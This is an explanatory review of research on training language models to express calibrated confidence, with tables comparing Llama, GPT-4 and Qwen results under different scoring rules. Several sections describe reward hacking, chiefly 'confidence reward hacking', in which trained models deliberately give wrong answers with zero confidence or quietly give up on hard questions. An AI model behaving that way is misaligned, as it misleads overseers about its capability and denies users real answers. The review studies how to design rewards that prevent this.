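A constant can matter if some texts don't receive it. Many training programs limit text length, and a program could assign a fixed reward, say −1, to any text that reaches the limit without ending. Without $C$, a finished paragraph that gives the right answer 10% would receive −2.30, so the policy would do better to ramble until the program cut it off. With $C$, the finished paragraph would receive 2.70, more than the −1 for rambling. This would explain the remark about reward hacking, but it is a guess, because the paper doesn't mention such a rule.

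The last safeguard is how Band and colleagues chose among the roughly 75 saved versions of the policy. They used the surrogate's rewards only to pick five finalists, then chose among those by ECE with Claude as the reader. This check could expose a version that had learned to exploit ForecastProbs in a way that didn't work on Claude.

The check has two weaknesses. It covers only the versions that the surrogate scored highest, which would be the worst affected if exploitation grew steadily through training. It also can't detect errors the surrogate learned from Claude, since Claude supplied the surrogate's training labels and then served as the judge.

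## Did the training improve calibration?

The only full test of decision-based reinforcement learning so far used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that newer models have surpassed. Band and colleagues compared three versions: the starting model before reinforcement learning, the model trained on correctness alone (Factuality RL), and the calibrated model.

Each version wrote paragraphs for questions from four collections:

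- **TriviaQA:** 11,313 trivia questions of the kind used in training, but not the same ones.
- **Jeopardy:** 10,638 quiz show clues, which Claude 2 reworded as direct questions.
- **SciQ:** 13,679 science exam questions, from elementary school to introductory college courses.
- **BioASQ:** 1,515 biomedical questions written by experts.

Claude 2 then acted as the reader, and its top answer counted as correct if it meant the same as the stored answer. Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, judged whether the answers matched for SciQ and BioASQ, where correct answers can be worded very differently. A paragraph that offered no answer counted as a wrong answer given with full confidence. Crowdworkers also read the paragraphs for 1,008 of the TriviaQA questions.

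| Questions | Model | Accuracy (95% interval) | ECE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factuality RL | 63.3% (62.4–64.2) | 0.367 (0.358–0.376) |
| | Starting model | 61.0% (60.1–61.9) | 0.166 (0.158–0.176) |
| | Calibrated model | 64.7% (63.9–65.6) | 0.108 (0.101–0.117) |
| Jeopardy | Factuality RL | 64.1% (63.1–65.0) | 0.359 (0.350–0.369) |
| | Starting model | 62.5% (61.5–63.4) | 0.162 (0.154–0.172) |
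| | Calibrated model | 65.7% (64.8–66.6) | 0.088 (0.082–0.098) |
| SciQ | Factuality RL | 56.1% (55.3–56.9) | 0.439 (0.431–0.447) |
| | Starting model | 54.9% (54.0–55.7) | 0.313 (0.306–0.323) |
| | Calibrated model | 56.9% (56.0–57.7) | 0.213 (0.205–0.222) |
| BioASQ | Factuality RL | 38.0% (37.7–38.4) | 0.620 (0.616–0.623) |
| | Starting model | 38.5% (38.2–38.9) | 0.389 (0.384–0.394) |
| | Calibrated model | 38.9% (38.4–39.4) | 0.342 (0.335–0.350) |
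| TriviaQA, human readers | Factuality RL | 59.6% (56.7–62.6) | 0.404 (0.374–0.434) |
| | Starting model | 57.4% (54.4–60.5) | 0.163 (0.135–0.192) |
| | Calibrated model | 60.1% (57.1–63.2) | 0.116 (0.091–0.145) |

The intervals reflect chance in the choice of test questions or, for BioASQ, differences between ten repeated evaluations. They don't show how much the results would vary between training runs, because the paper reports only one trained model of each kind.

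### Which comparison shows the effect of reinforcement learning?

The widest gap in the table, between Factuality RL and the calibrated model, is the least informative about reinforcement learning. Factuality RL doesn't write confidence statements, so the evaluation assigns all its answers a confidence of 1. Its ECE is therefore one minus its accuracy, or 1 − 0.633 = 0.367 on TriviaQA. Assigning full confidence is reasonable, since the human readers also took paragraphs without confidence statements as practically certain (1 − 0.596 = 0.404). But it means such a model can lower its ECE only by getting more answers right.

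Reinforcement learning lowered the starting model's ECE on TriviaQA by 0.058. The calibrated model's ECE there is 0.259 lower than Factuality RL's, but the starting model's was already 0.201 lower. Reinforcement learning accounts for 27% of the total difference on Jeopardy, 44% on SciQ and 17% on BioASQ. Most of the improvement over Factuality RL therefore comes from writing down a confidence at all.

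The smaller effect is still consistent. The two models' intervals don't overlap on any of the four collections with Claude as the reader, though they overlap slightly with human readers. Treating the two human results as independent gives the drop of 0.047 a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.09, so the drop is probably real but could be small.

The scoring rule may not explain all of this step, because the calibrated model had also trained on stored answers, which the starting model had not. The paper doesn't include a version of the starting model trained on correctness alone, which would have separated the effect of the new reward from that of the new information. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA results, training on correctness alone left a model badly overconfident, which suggests that the scoring rule does matter.

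### More right answers, or lower confidence?

ECE can fall because a model becomes more accurate or because it becomes less confident. If the readers' forecasts were overconfident at every level, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, and the published figures are enough to split the improvement:

| Questions | Fall in ECE | From higher accuracy | From lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
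| TriviaQA | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Jeopardy | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| BioASQ | 0.047 | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.020 |

These are estimates, and the assumption behind them is safer for SciQ and BioASQ, where the errors are large, than for the two quiz collections. On TriviaQA, about two-thirds of the improvement seems to come from better answers. On the science questions, nearly all of it comes from expressing more doubt, which is more interesting because the model had no training on those subjects. Its confidence is still too high, though, by about 34 points on BioASQ.

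The extra accuracy is expected, because the log score also rewards correct answers. Band and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning improved the starting model's accuracy more than the comparison model's. This holds on TriviaQA (3.8 points against 2.2), Jeopardy and SciQ, but on BioASQ both models gained little (0.4 points against 0.5).

Stating confidence didn't reduce accuracy. The calibrated model was slightly more accurate than Factuality RL on every collection, though the intervals overlapped each time. The most accurate Llama model on SciQ and BioASQ was one trained to imitate paragraphs by Claude 2, which scored 57.0% and 39.8%. Its ECE was 0.430 on SciQ and 0.602 on BioASQ because it stated no confidence.

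### Would a fixed correction have done as well?

The starting model was about 17 points overconfident on trivia. Anyone with a set of answered trivia questions could measure this and subtract 17 points from every forecast. That would remove nearly all of the average overconfidence on Jeopardy, and reduce it from about 31 points to 15 on SciQ and from 39 to 22 on BioASQ. The calibrated model's errors on SciQ and BioASQ are larger, at 21 and 34 points.

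This is a best case for the correction. The real ECE would be higher if the starting model is far too confident in some bins and about right in others, which is likely. The correction also doesn't change accuracy, and it adjusts the forecast but not the text, so a reader would have to know about it. Still, it takes little compute compared with training four models, and the numbers are close enough that any future test should include the comparison. Band and colleagues don't report this comparison. They argue that established recalibration methods don't apply to texts with many claims.

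*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way around that obstacle. The method estimates the confidence that an answer's wording conveys, corrects that estimate with Platt scaling (a smooth curve fitted to past answers), and has a language model rewrite the answer to match the corrected estimate. It works on answers that are already written and needs no reinforcement learning.

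### Biographies, claim by claim

The question collections test only one answer per paragraph. To test the other claims a text makes, Band and colleagues had the models write short biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia entries, a task not used in training. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, discarded the subjective ones and compared the rest with passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

Claude also had to decide how confident each claim sounded, which was easy when the claim gave a percentage. For verbal hedges, it received a list based on Thomas Wallsten's research into how people understand such phrases. The list put "possible" at 30%, "likely" at 75% and "almost certain" at 95%, and Claude extrapolated to phrases that weren't on it.

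The starting model got 44.5% of its claims right, with an ECE of 0.301 (interval 0.292 to 0.314). The calibrated model got 46.8% right, with an ECE of 0.266 (0.253 to 0.280). Factuality RL got 39.9% right, with an ECE of 0.601. Calibration training helped on a new task and on claims beyond the central answer, but it reduced the ECE by only about 12%, compared with 35% on TriviaQA.

Band and colleagues were surprised that the starting model was more accurate than Factuality RL, which had been trained on correctness. They attributed this to vagueness, because models that express confidence write more claims that are less precise but still objective and true. Their sample biographies of Griselda Blanco, a Colombian drug trafficker, include examples of both kinds of claim. Factuality RL wrote that she was on the FBI's list of its ten most wanted fugitives in 1985, which is false if the agency,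 the list or the year is wrong. The calibrated model's claim is much harder to get wrong. It wrote that it was "confident she was arrested multiple times and imprisoned" but didn't know the details.

Repetition may also help. The calibrated model calls Blanco a drug lord at the start of its paragraph on her and again, with certainty, at the end. If the fact-checker counted both statements, the model got credit twice for the same safe claim.

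A model that doesn't know the year should leave it out, but this vagueness means the models made different kinds of claims, so their accuracy and ECE are hard to compare. By the same arithmetic as before, about 0.023 of the 0.035 drop in ECE comes from higher accuracy. Some of the accuracy gain could come from even safer statements, and the published results don't include the number of claims per biography or any measure of how specific they are.

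To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues not only let each model write its own text but also give every model the same finished text to rate one sentence at a time. In this second test, differences in calibration can't come from what the models chose to claim. The test would be awkward for Band and colleagues' model, which states its confidence as it writes.

### The comparison with GPT-4

Band and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-4, in a version from November 2023, with four kinds of prompt. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

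| Model | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Llama 2 7B | 64.7%, 0.108 | 65.7%, 0.088 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 38.9%, 0.342 | 46.8%, 0.266 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 78.0%, 0.220 | 77.6%, 0.224 | 66.2%, 0.338 | 62.1%, 0.379 | 71.8%, 0.282 |
| GPT-4, eight fact-checked examples | 80.8%, 0.192 | 82.3%, 0.177 | 71.6%, 0.284 | 63.4%, 0.366 | not reported |
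| GPT-4, asked to state probabilities | 77.7%, 0.212 | 78.0%, 0.207 | 68.5%, 0.304 | 62.3%, 0.356 | 76.0%, 0.210 |
| GPT-4, eight examples with confidence | 80.4%, 0.119 | 80.3%, 0.130 | 70.5%, 0.225 | 61.4%, 0.281 | not reported |

The small calibrated model has a lower ECE than plain GPT-4 in every test, even though it has far less factual knowledge. Most of the gap arises because plain GPT-4 doesn't state its confidence, as with Factuality RL. Asking GPT-4 for probabilities changed its ECE surprisingly little on the question datasets. On TriviaQA it was 0.212, close to the 0.223 that complete certainty in every answer would have given. Asking helped much more on biographies, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.210, compared with 0.266 for the calibrated model.

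The strongest baseline is GPT-4 prompted with eight example paragraphs that summarize several of its own drafts and state confidence. It is clearly better calibrated than the Llama model on BioASQ and clearly worse on Jeopardy. On TriviaQA and SciQ the intervals overlap. The researchers tested GPT-4 on only 1,000 questions from each of the three larger collections. A small sample tends to raise the ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy within a bin count as errors, so narrow leads for the Llama model are little evidence that it is better calibrated.

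A lower ECE doesn't make the small model the better source. The user in the earlier example loses 1 by giving a wrong answer and 0.3 by refraining. If she believes everything plain GPT-4 writes about trivia, she answers every time and loses 0.22 per question on average. The calibrated model's top answer is wrong for about 35 questions in 100. To lose no more than 0.22 with that model, she would have to refrain on at least 19 of those 35 and never refrain when the answer was right. The paper argues, reasonably, that a weak model can be well calibrated with the right objective, but a user who can choose would usually want the more accurate model.

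### One commercial model in many roles

Claude 2 supplied training material, helped choose the final version of the policy, and then read the test paragraphs and checked the biographies. A phrase that Claude 2 interprets differently from most people could therefore pass every automated check.

The human results are evidence against a serious problem of this kind. With people, ECE was 0.163 for the starting model and 0.116 for the calibrated model. With Claude, it was 0.166 and 0.108. But people read only trivia paragraphs, in which the central claim usually comes with a percentage. They also saw the correct answer, because they had to mark whether their top answer was right. They were therefore checking what confidence the text conveys, which is a narrower task than forming a belief from it. No human readers checked the science questions or the biographies, which are the basis for the claim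 of generalization. In the biographies, at least, more of the confidence is expressed in words.

Part of the improvement may come from how Band and colleagues selected the final model, not from the reward. They picked the calibrated model from five finalists by lowest ECE. They applied the same rule to Factuality RL, but that model's confidence is fixed at 1, so the version with the lowest ECE is the most accurate one. The starting model did not go through this selection. The test questions were different from those used for selection, so the reported ECE isn't inflated in the usual sense. Reporting the ECE of all five finalists would show how much the selection contributed.

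### Reliability diagrams and missing measures

A model can also get a low ECE by giving the same confidence for every answer. Band and colleagues raise this concern and address it with reliability diagrams. On TriviaQA, the calibrated model's confidences cover a wide range and stay close to the diagonal, whether the readers are people or Claude, so a constant confidence doesn't explain the low ECE there. On BioASQ the confidences also vary, but an average gap of 34 points means that many of them must lie far from the diagonal.

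A diagram shows that the confidences vary in a useful way, but not how useful the variation is. The Brier score would have measured this. It stays finite when a reader gives the right answer a probability of zero, so it avoids the objection to the log score. For the top answer, it needs only the confidence and whether the answer was right, and the evaluation already recorded both. The score could have helped determine whether reinforcement learning made the model better at separating its strong claims from its weak ones or mainly lowered its confidence.

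The paper also uses only the log score, so it doesn't show whether the Brier score would have trained a better or worse model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares the two for models that forecast events with a single number. The model trained on the log score had the lowest ECE, while the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at ranking events that happened above those that didn't. The log score therefore looks like a sensible choice for someone who will report ECE. It is unknown whether the same holds when the forecasts being scored come from a reader of the model's text.

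### Newer models

No study appears to have repeated decision-based reinforcement learning on a model from 2025 or 2026. The literature is large, so an overlooked replication could exist, but the work that builds most directly on the 2024 paper leaves out the reinforcement learning.

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, come closest. They adopt the idea that a text should lead its user to calibrated decisions, and they too replace the user with a language model, mostly Llama 3.1 8B. Their reasons for not using Band and colleagues' training method are that it requires fine-tuning three language models, that PPO is known to be unstable, and that the method doesn't directly cover answers based on retrieved documents.

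Their own method, CalibRAG, moves the forecast to before the text exists:

1. A search returns 20 documents for the user's query.
2. A trained forecaster estimates, for each document, the probability that a user who reads a text based on it will answer the question correctly.
3. The language model writes its text from the document with the highest estimate.
4. The simulated user receives the text and the estimate, and decides.

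The researchers had the simulated user answer ten times for each document, then trained the forecaster with the log score to predict the share of correct answers. On HotpotQA, CalibRAG reached an accuracy of 42.4% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.106, compared with 38.5% and 0.248 when GPT-3.5 ranked the documents instead.

The CalibRAG results, obtained with a newer model and a proper score, support the aim of calibrating a user's decisions. They don't test whether rewarding a writer for its reader's forecasts works, because CalibRAG's writer receives no reward and the confidence is a separate number alongside the text. The baselines include models fine-tuned to state their confidence as a number or a phrase, but not the 2024 calibrated model.

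Jang and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to state a numerical confidence became more accurate when given a retrieved document, but also more overconfident. Band and colleagues' model learned to state its confidence while answering from memory, so its percentages could also be too high if it answered from search results, as chatbots now often do.

Other related methods use different rewards. *LACIE* (2024) also fine-tunes a language model with a listener in mind. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 26-billion-parameter judge reads a response and estimates the probability that its final answer is correct. The reward is that probability after recalibration. Because it depends on the judge's confidence rather than the writer's, the writer gains nothing by admitting doubt.

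A partial re-test would take fairly little work, since the code and prompts are public and the calibrated model's weights are on Hugging Face's *linguistic calibration lc rl wdiff* page. Someone could run the original paragraphs past a reader from another company, record the Brier score and add the fixed correction as a baseline, without training anything. Testing whether the reward still helps a model that makes far fewer mistakes than Llama 2 7B would take a new training run.

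## What changes when the model's own stated number is scored, without a reader?

Most later methods drop the reader. The model gives one answer and a number $q$ between 0 and 1, its stated chance that the answer is right. A program checks the answer against an answer key and scores $q$ against the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This is much cheaper than Band and colleagues' procedure because it needs no forecasts from a commercial model and no surrogate reader. It also removes the risk that a reader misunderstands the text.

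The user also gets less information, because the number covers only the answer the model chose. Even perfect training would produce only confidence calibration, which isn't enough for the doctor who must not miss condition A.

The model can also change what the score measures. In Band and colleagues' design, the question and its correct answer are fixed before the model writes anything. When the model's own stated number is scored, the score depends on whether the model's own answer is right, and the model can choose an answer that is predictably wrong.

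### How a wrong answer can earn the best score

When the Brier score is applied to the model's own stated probability, the model can get the highest possible reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong. It can nearly always find such an answer, even though it can seldom be certain of a right one. For example, when asked for a gene, it can name a random city and state a 0% chance of being right. That is perfectly calibrated, and the reward is $-(0-0)^2 = 0$. If it instead answers honestly and correctly states a 60% chance of being right, it gets −0.16 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, or −0.24 on average.

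Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*: the policy raises its reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating low confidence. The obvious remedy is to add a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, but whether this works depends on the score. The table gives the expected reward when the model honestly states the chance $p$ that its answer is right:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Bonus + log score | Bonus + twice the Brier score | Bonus + Brier score |
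|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

With the bonus and the log score, an honest guess earns more than a deliberate error only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. With the bonus and twice the Brier score, the threshold is 50%. The last column is the only one in which every honest attempt earns more than giving up.

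### Why the bonus and the Brier score work together

The last column is the reward that Damani and colleagues use in their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the best number to state is $q = p$, because the last term can only lower the reward, and this choice makes it 0. The reward is then $p^2$, which is higher for answers more likely to be right. The best response is therefore the answer most likely to be right, stated with its true probability.

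On hard questions, though, an honest attempt earns little more than a deliberate error. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, the difference is only 0.01, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone.

A more general argument shows why other combinations fail. Let $R_1(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $q$, and $R_0(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. At honest confidence, the expected reward is $V(p) = p\,R_1(p) + (1-p)\,R_0(p)$, and its derivative is

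$$V'(p) = R_1(p) - R_0(p) + \bigl[\,p\,R_1'(p) + (1-p)\,R_0'(p)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket is 0 because, under a proper score, the expected reward peaks when the stated number equals $p$. The reward therefore favours answers that are more likely to be right wherever $R_1 > R_0$. With such a score, higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, so the gap between the two rewards is smallest near $q = 0$. The only remaining condition is that, at a stated confidence of 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

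When a model states 0% confidence, RLCR gives it a reward of 0 whether its answer is right or wrong, so RLCR just meets the condition that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. If the Brier score has a weight of $k$, a right answer at 0% earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition fails for any weight above 1. With a weight of 2, a right answer earns $-1$, so a model that has stated 0% gets a higher reward by making sure its answer is wrong. The log score fails at every weight because a right answer at 0% earns minus infinity.

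Damani and colleagues proved this for rewards that add a constant bonus to a proper score. Tan and colleagues extended the result to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. They call a reward with this property *non-hackable*, in either a weak or a strict sense. A reward for correctness alone is only weakly non-hackable, because it never favours a wrong answer but gives the model no reason to state an honest number.

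The log score no longer gives the model an incentive to fail if the program sets a minimum for the stated confidence and gives the score a small enough weight. Tan and colleagues let the model state whole percentages, which the program converts to values between 1/202 and 201/202. With a weight of about 0.19, the lowest value is just high enough to remove the incentive.

### The link to abstention

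Tan and colleagues show that these rewards are closely related to a proposal by Adam Kalai and colleagues for tests that don't encourage guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold the test sets. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. The expected result of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

so it pays to answer only if the chance of being right is above $t$.

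A single test of this kind reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below one threshold. Suppose instead that the model states $q$ once and a program takes the test for it at every threshold, answering whenever $t$ is below $q$ and abstaining otherwise. With a weight $w(t)$ for each threshold, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

$$R_1(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_0(q) = -\int_0^q \frac{t}{1-t}\,w(t)\,dt$$

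Setting $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a weighted mixture of such tests, plus a constant for right answers that is at least as large as the constant for wrong ones.

This explains intuitively why RLCR can't be hacked. A model that states 0% abstains from every test and earns nothing. If it has any chance of being right, it can do better by entering only the tests worth entering.

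The choice of weights matters even among non-hackable rewards. If every threshold has a weight of 1, a right answer earns $q$ and a wrong one earns $q + \log(1-q)$, a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% instead of 60% lowers the expected reward by 0.077, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Under RLCR, either error lowers the expected reward by 0.04. The hybrid therefore suits applications in which overconfidence is the worse mistake. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less overconfident models.

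### Why the reader's forecast avoids the problem

Band and colleagues use a log score without a correctness bonus, which would be the worst choice for scoring a model's own stated confidence in its answer. It works for them because the reward depends only on how much probability the reader gives to the true answer.

Suppose the model's knowledge supports A with 60% and B with 40%. If the log score applies to the model's own number, "A, 60%" scores −0.67 on average, while "C, 0%" scores 0. With a reader, a paragraph that gives 60% to A and 40% to B also averages −0.67, but a paragraph that only rules out C gives no probability to A or B, one of which is the right answer. Under the full reward, which includes the constant of 5, the first paragraph averages 4.33 and the second gets −9.21.

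The reader's log score also needs no separate bonus for correctness, because it already rises when the model knows more.

A badly chosen reward for a stated number encourages the policy to give up on hard questions. The surrogate reader's reward penalizes giving up so heavily that it can instead encourage the policy to overstate its confidence in the answers it can name.

### Does hacking happen in practice?

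Damani and colleagues first tested the log score on a toy game. Each round had five options with hidden probabilities. The model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one. It could also give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. When trained on the bonus plus the log score, it did this nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its ECE was perfect. With the RLCR reward, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02.

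On HotpotQA, however, the same log reward did not cause such a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and the ECE was 0.07. Damani and colleagues concluded that hacking may not occur on many datasets and probably depends on the data and model size.

Tan and colleagues did find it on ordinary questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. In HotpotQA-Modified they removed two of the source paragraphs at random, which makes a question harder if the answer depends on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training with each reward:

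| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Log score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bonus + log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Bonus + twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
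| Bonus + log score with weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 31.4 |
| Bonus + Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |

The results on HotpotQA-Modified fit the theory. When the Brier score counted double in the reward, the model kept 84% of its accuracy on easy questions but only 46% on hard ones, where an honest attempt is more likely to earn less than a deliberately wrong answer. By the end of training, a model could answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

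This selective form of hacking may be harder to notice than a total collapse. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on a subset of questions. A developer who looked only at average accuracy and calibration might conclude that training had succeeded.

An incentive to hack doesn't guarantee that a model will hack. On hard BigMath problems, where the model was right about a third of the time, twice the Brier score should have favoured giving up on many of them, yet accuracy barely fell. On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to zero. A policy can only learn a behaviour it sometimes produces, so chance events early in training may matter, but neither paper shows when a model will learn to hack. The difference between the two groups' HotpotQA results is also unexplained. The smaller model probably had more questions below the 65%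 threshold, and the groups also differed in how they modified the dataset and ran the training.

A non-hackable reward can still reduce accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained on the Brier-log hybrid got 33.1% right, 20 percentage points lower than the model trained on correctness alone. The hybrid gives little reward for attempting hard problems. If a model has a 40% chance of success and states its confidence honestly, an attempt earns 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under the reward for correctness alone. This may explain the lower accuracy, although Tan and colleagues don't test it.

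### What RLCR achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight source paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model could only guess at many answers. In each response, the model reasoned about the question, answered it, analysed what might be wrong with the answer and then stated its confidence. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generated 32 responses to each question and compared each response's reward with the group's average. They used no KL penalty, so only the reward could protect against reward hacking.

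They compared RLCR with the same model trained on correctness alone, and with a two-model system. In the latter, the model trained on correctness answered the question, and a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier estimated the chance that the answer was right. The last three columns are averages over six datasets that were not used in training, covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense:

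| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier error | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other Brier error | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness + classifier (log score) | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness + classifier (Brier score) | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
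| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA the classifiers did almost as well as RLCR, so RLCR's main benefit on questions similar to its training data is that it needs only one model.

The advantage is clearer on the other datasets. A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier error of exactly 0.25, whatever the answers are. Both classifiers did worse than that on unfamiliar questions, while RLCR did modestly better. RLCR's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

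A model can also look well calibrated on one dataset by coincidence, and averaging over several datasets can hide this. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, every method was right about 90% of the time. The model trained on correctness alone stated 85 to 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated there.

The results on mathematics were less favourable to RLCR. Training on 15,000 problems reduced its ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifiers also reached 0.10. The classifiers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones: they gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR, though a variant of RLCR with a short warm-up by imitation matched the classifiers.

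Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written analysis of doubts. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its HotpotQA ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The size of the benefit varies between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 when trained with RLCR and 0.38 when trained on correctness alone. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

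Lee and Lee (2026) tested RLCR separately in *RL-ARC*, where they trained their own RLCR models as a baseline. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.40 to 0.22 but also lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. RLCR can therefore lower accuracy in practice. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the best possible policy, not the one that limited training will produce.

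### Other ways to reward a stated number

Another way to prevent reward hacking is to stop the calibration reward from affecting how the model chooses its answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues reward the stated confidence using a log score with capped penalties. The cap keeps the reward finite, but a model could still get the best score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The researchers found that training is more stable, and accuracy holds up better, when the reward changes only how the model states its confidence.

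Damani and colleagues tried a version of this with the Brier score. They started from the model already trained on correctness and applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence. When they applied it to the whole response, accuracy fell to 0. With the restriction, accuracy was 62.0% and the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08. The model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall, but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 69% for RLCR.

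The same risk exists in long texts, which is why Zhang and colleagues' method, *LoVeC*, needs an extra reward for informative content.

RLCR also has no way to keep the model's confidences in rival answers consistent. If a question has only one right answer and the model gives different answers across several samples, the average confidence for each distinct answer should add up to at most 100% in total. Damani and colleagues found totals close to 100% on HotpotQA but well above it on unfamiliar datasets.

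In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the model give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier error. If only one answer can be right, an additional format reward keeps the total confidence at or below 100%. With three answers, each answer's Brier error has a third of the weight of the bonus for getting it right, which is below the limit of 1 for a reward that can't be hacked.

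The model's output resembles the reader's forecast in Band and colleagues' work. For an underweight patient who had a fever and was coughing up blood, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. These sum to 100%, as if exactly one diagnosis had to be right, although the dataset accepts several plausible diagnoses per patient.

On that dataset, a model trained this way named an average of 0.77 accepted diagnoses in a set of three, using 510 tokens. Three separate responses from an ordinary RLCR model contained an average of 0.65 and used 1,378 tokens. But the first answer in the set was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. That loss might be acceptable to a doctor who wants a list of possibilities, but not to someone who reads only the first answer. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the set of answers as a whole.

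Lee and Lee keep the single answer but ask the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. They add two penalties to the RLCR reward: one for right answers, which grows with the gap between the model's confidence in its answer and in its reasoning, and one for wrong answers, which grows with its confidence in its reasoning. On six datasets outside mathematics, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.20 to 0.16 and raised its accuracy from 46.0% to 47.3%.

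The combined reward is no longer proper for the answer's confidence. If both penalties have a weight of $\lambda$, the expected reward is highest when the model states

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

With a weight of 1, the model should therefore state only 48% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. This can reduce the ECE of a model that is still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would make an otherwise well-calibrated model underconfident.

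That shift requires both penalties, so it can't explain the whole improvement. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the ECE was 0.15, slightly lower than with both. An ideal policy could avoid this penalty by always stating 0% confidence in its reasoning, without changing its confidence in the answer. In practice, a model that learns to write lower numbers for its reasoning may also write lower numbers for its answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation, since the model didn't get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on the unfamiliar datasets.

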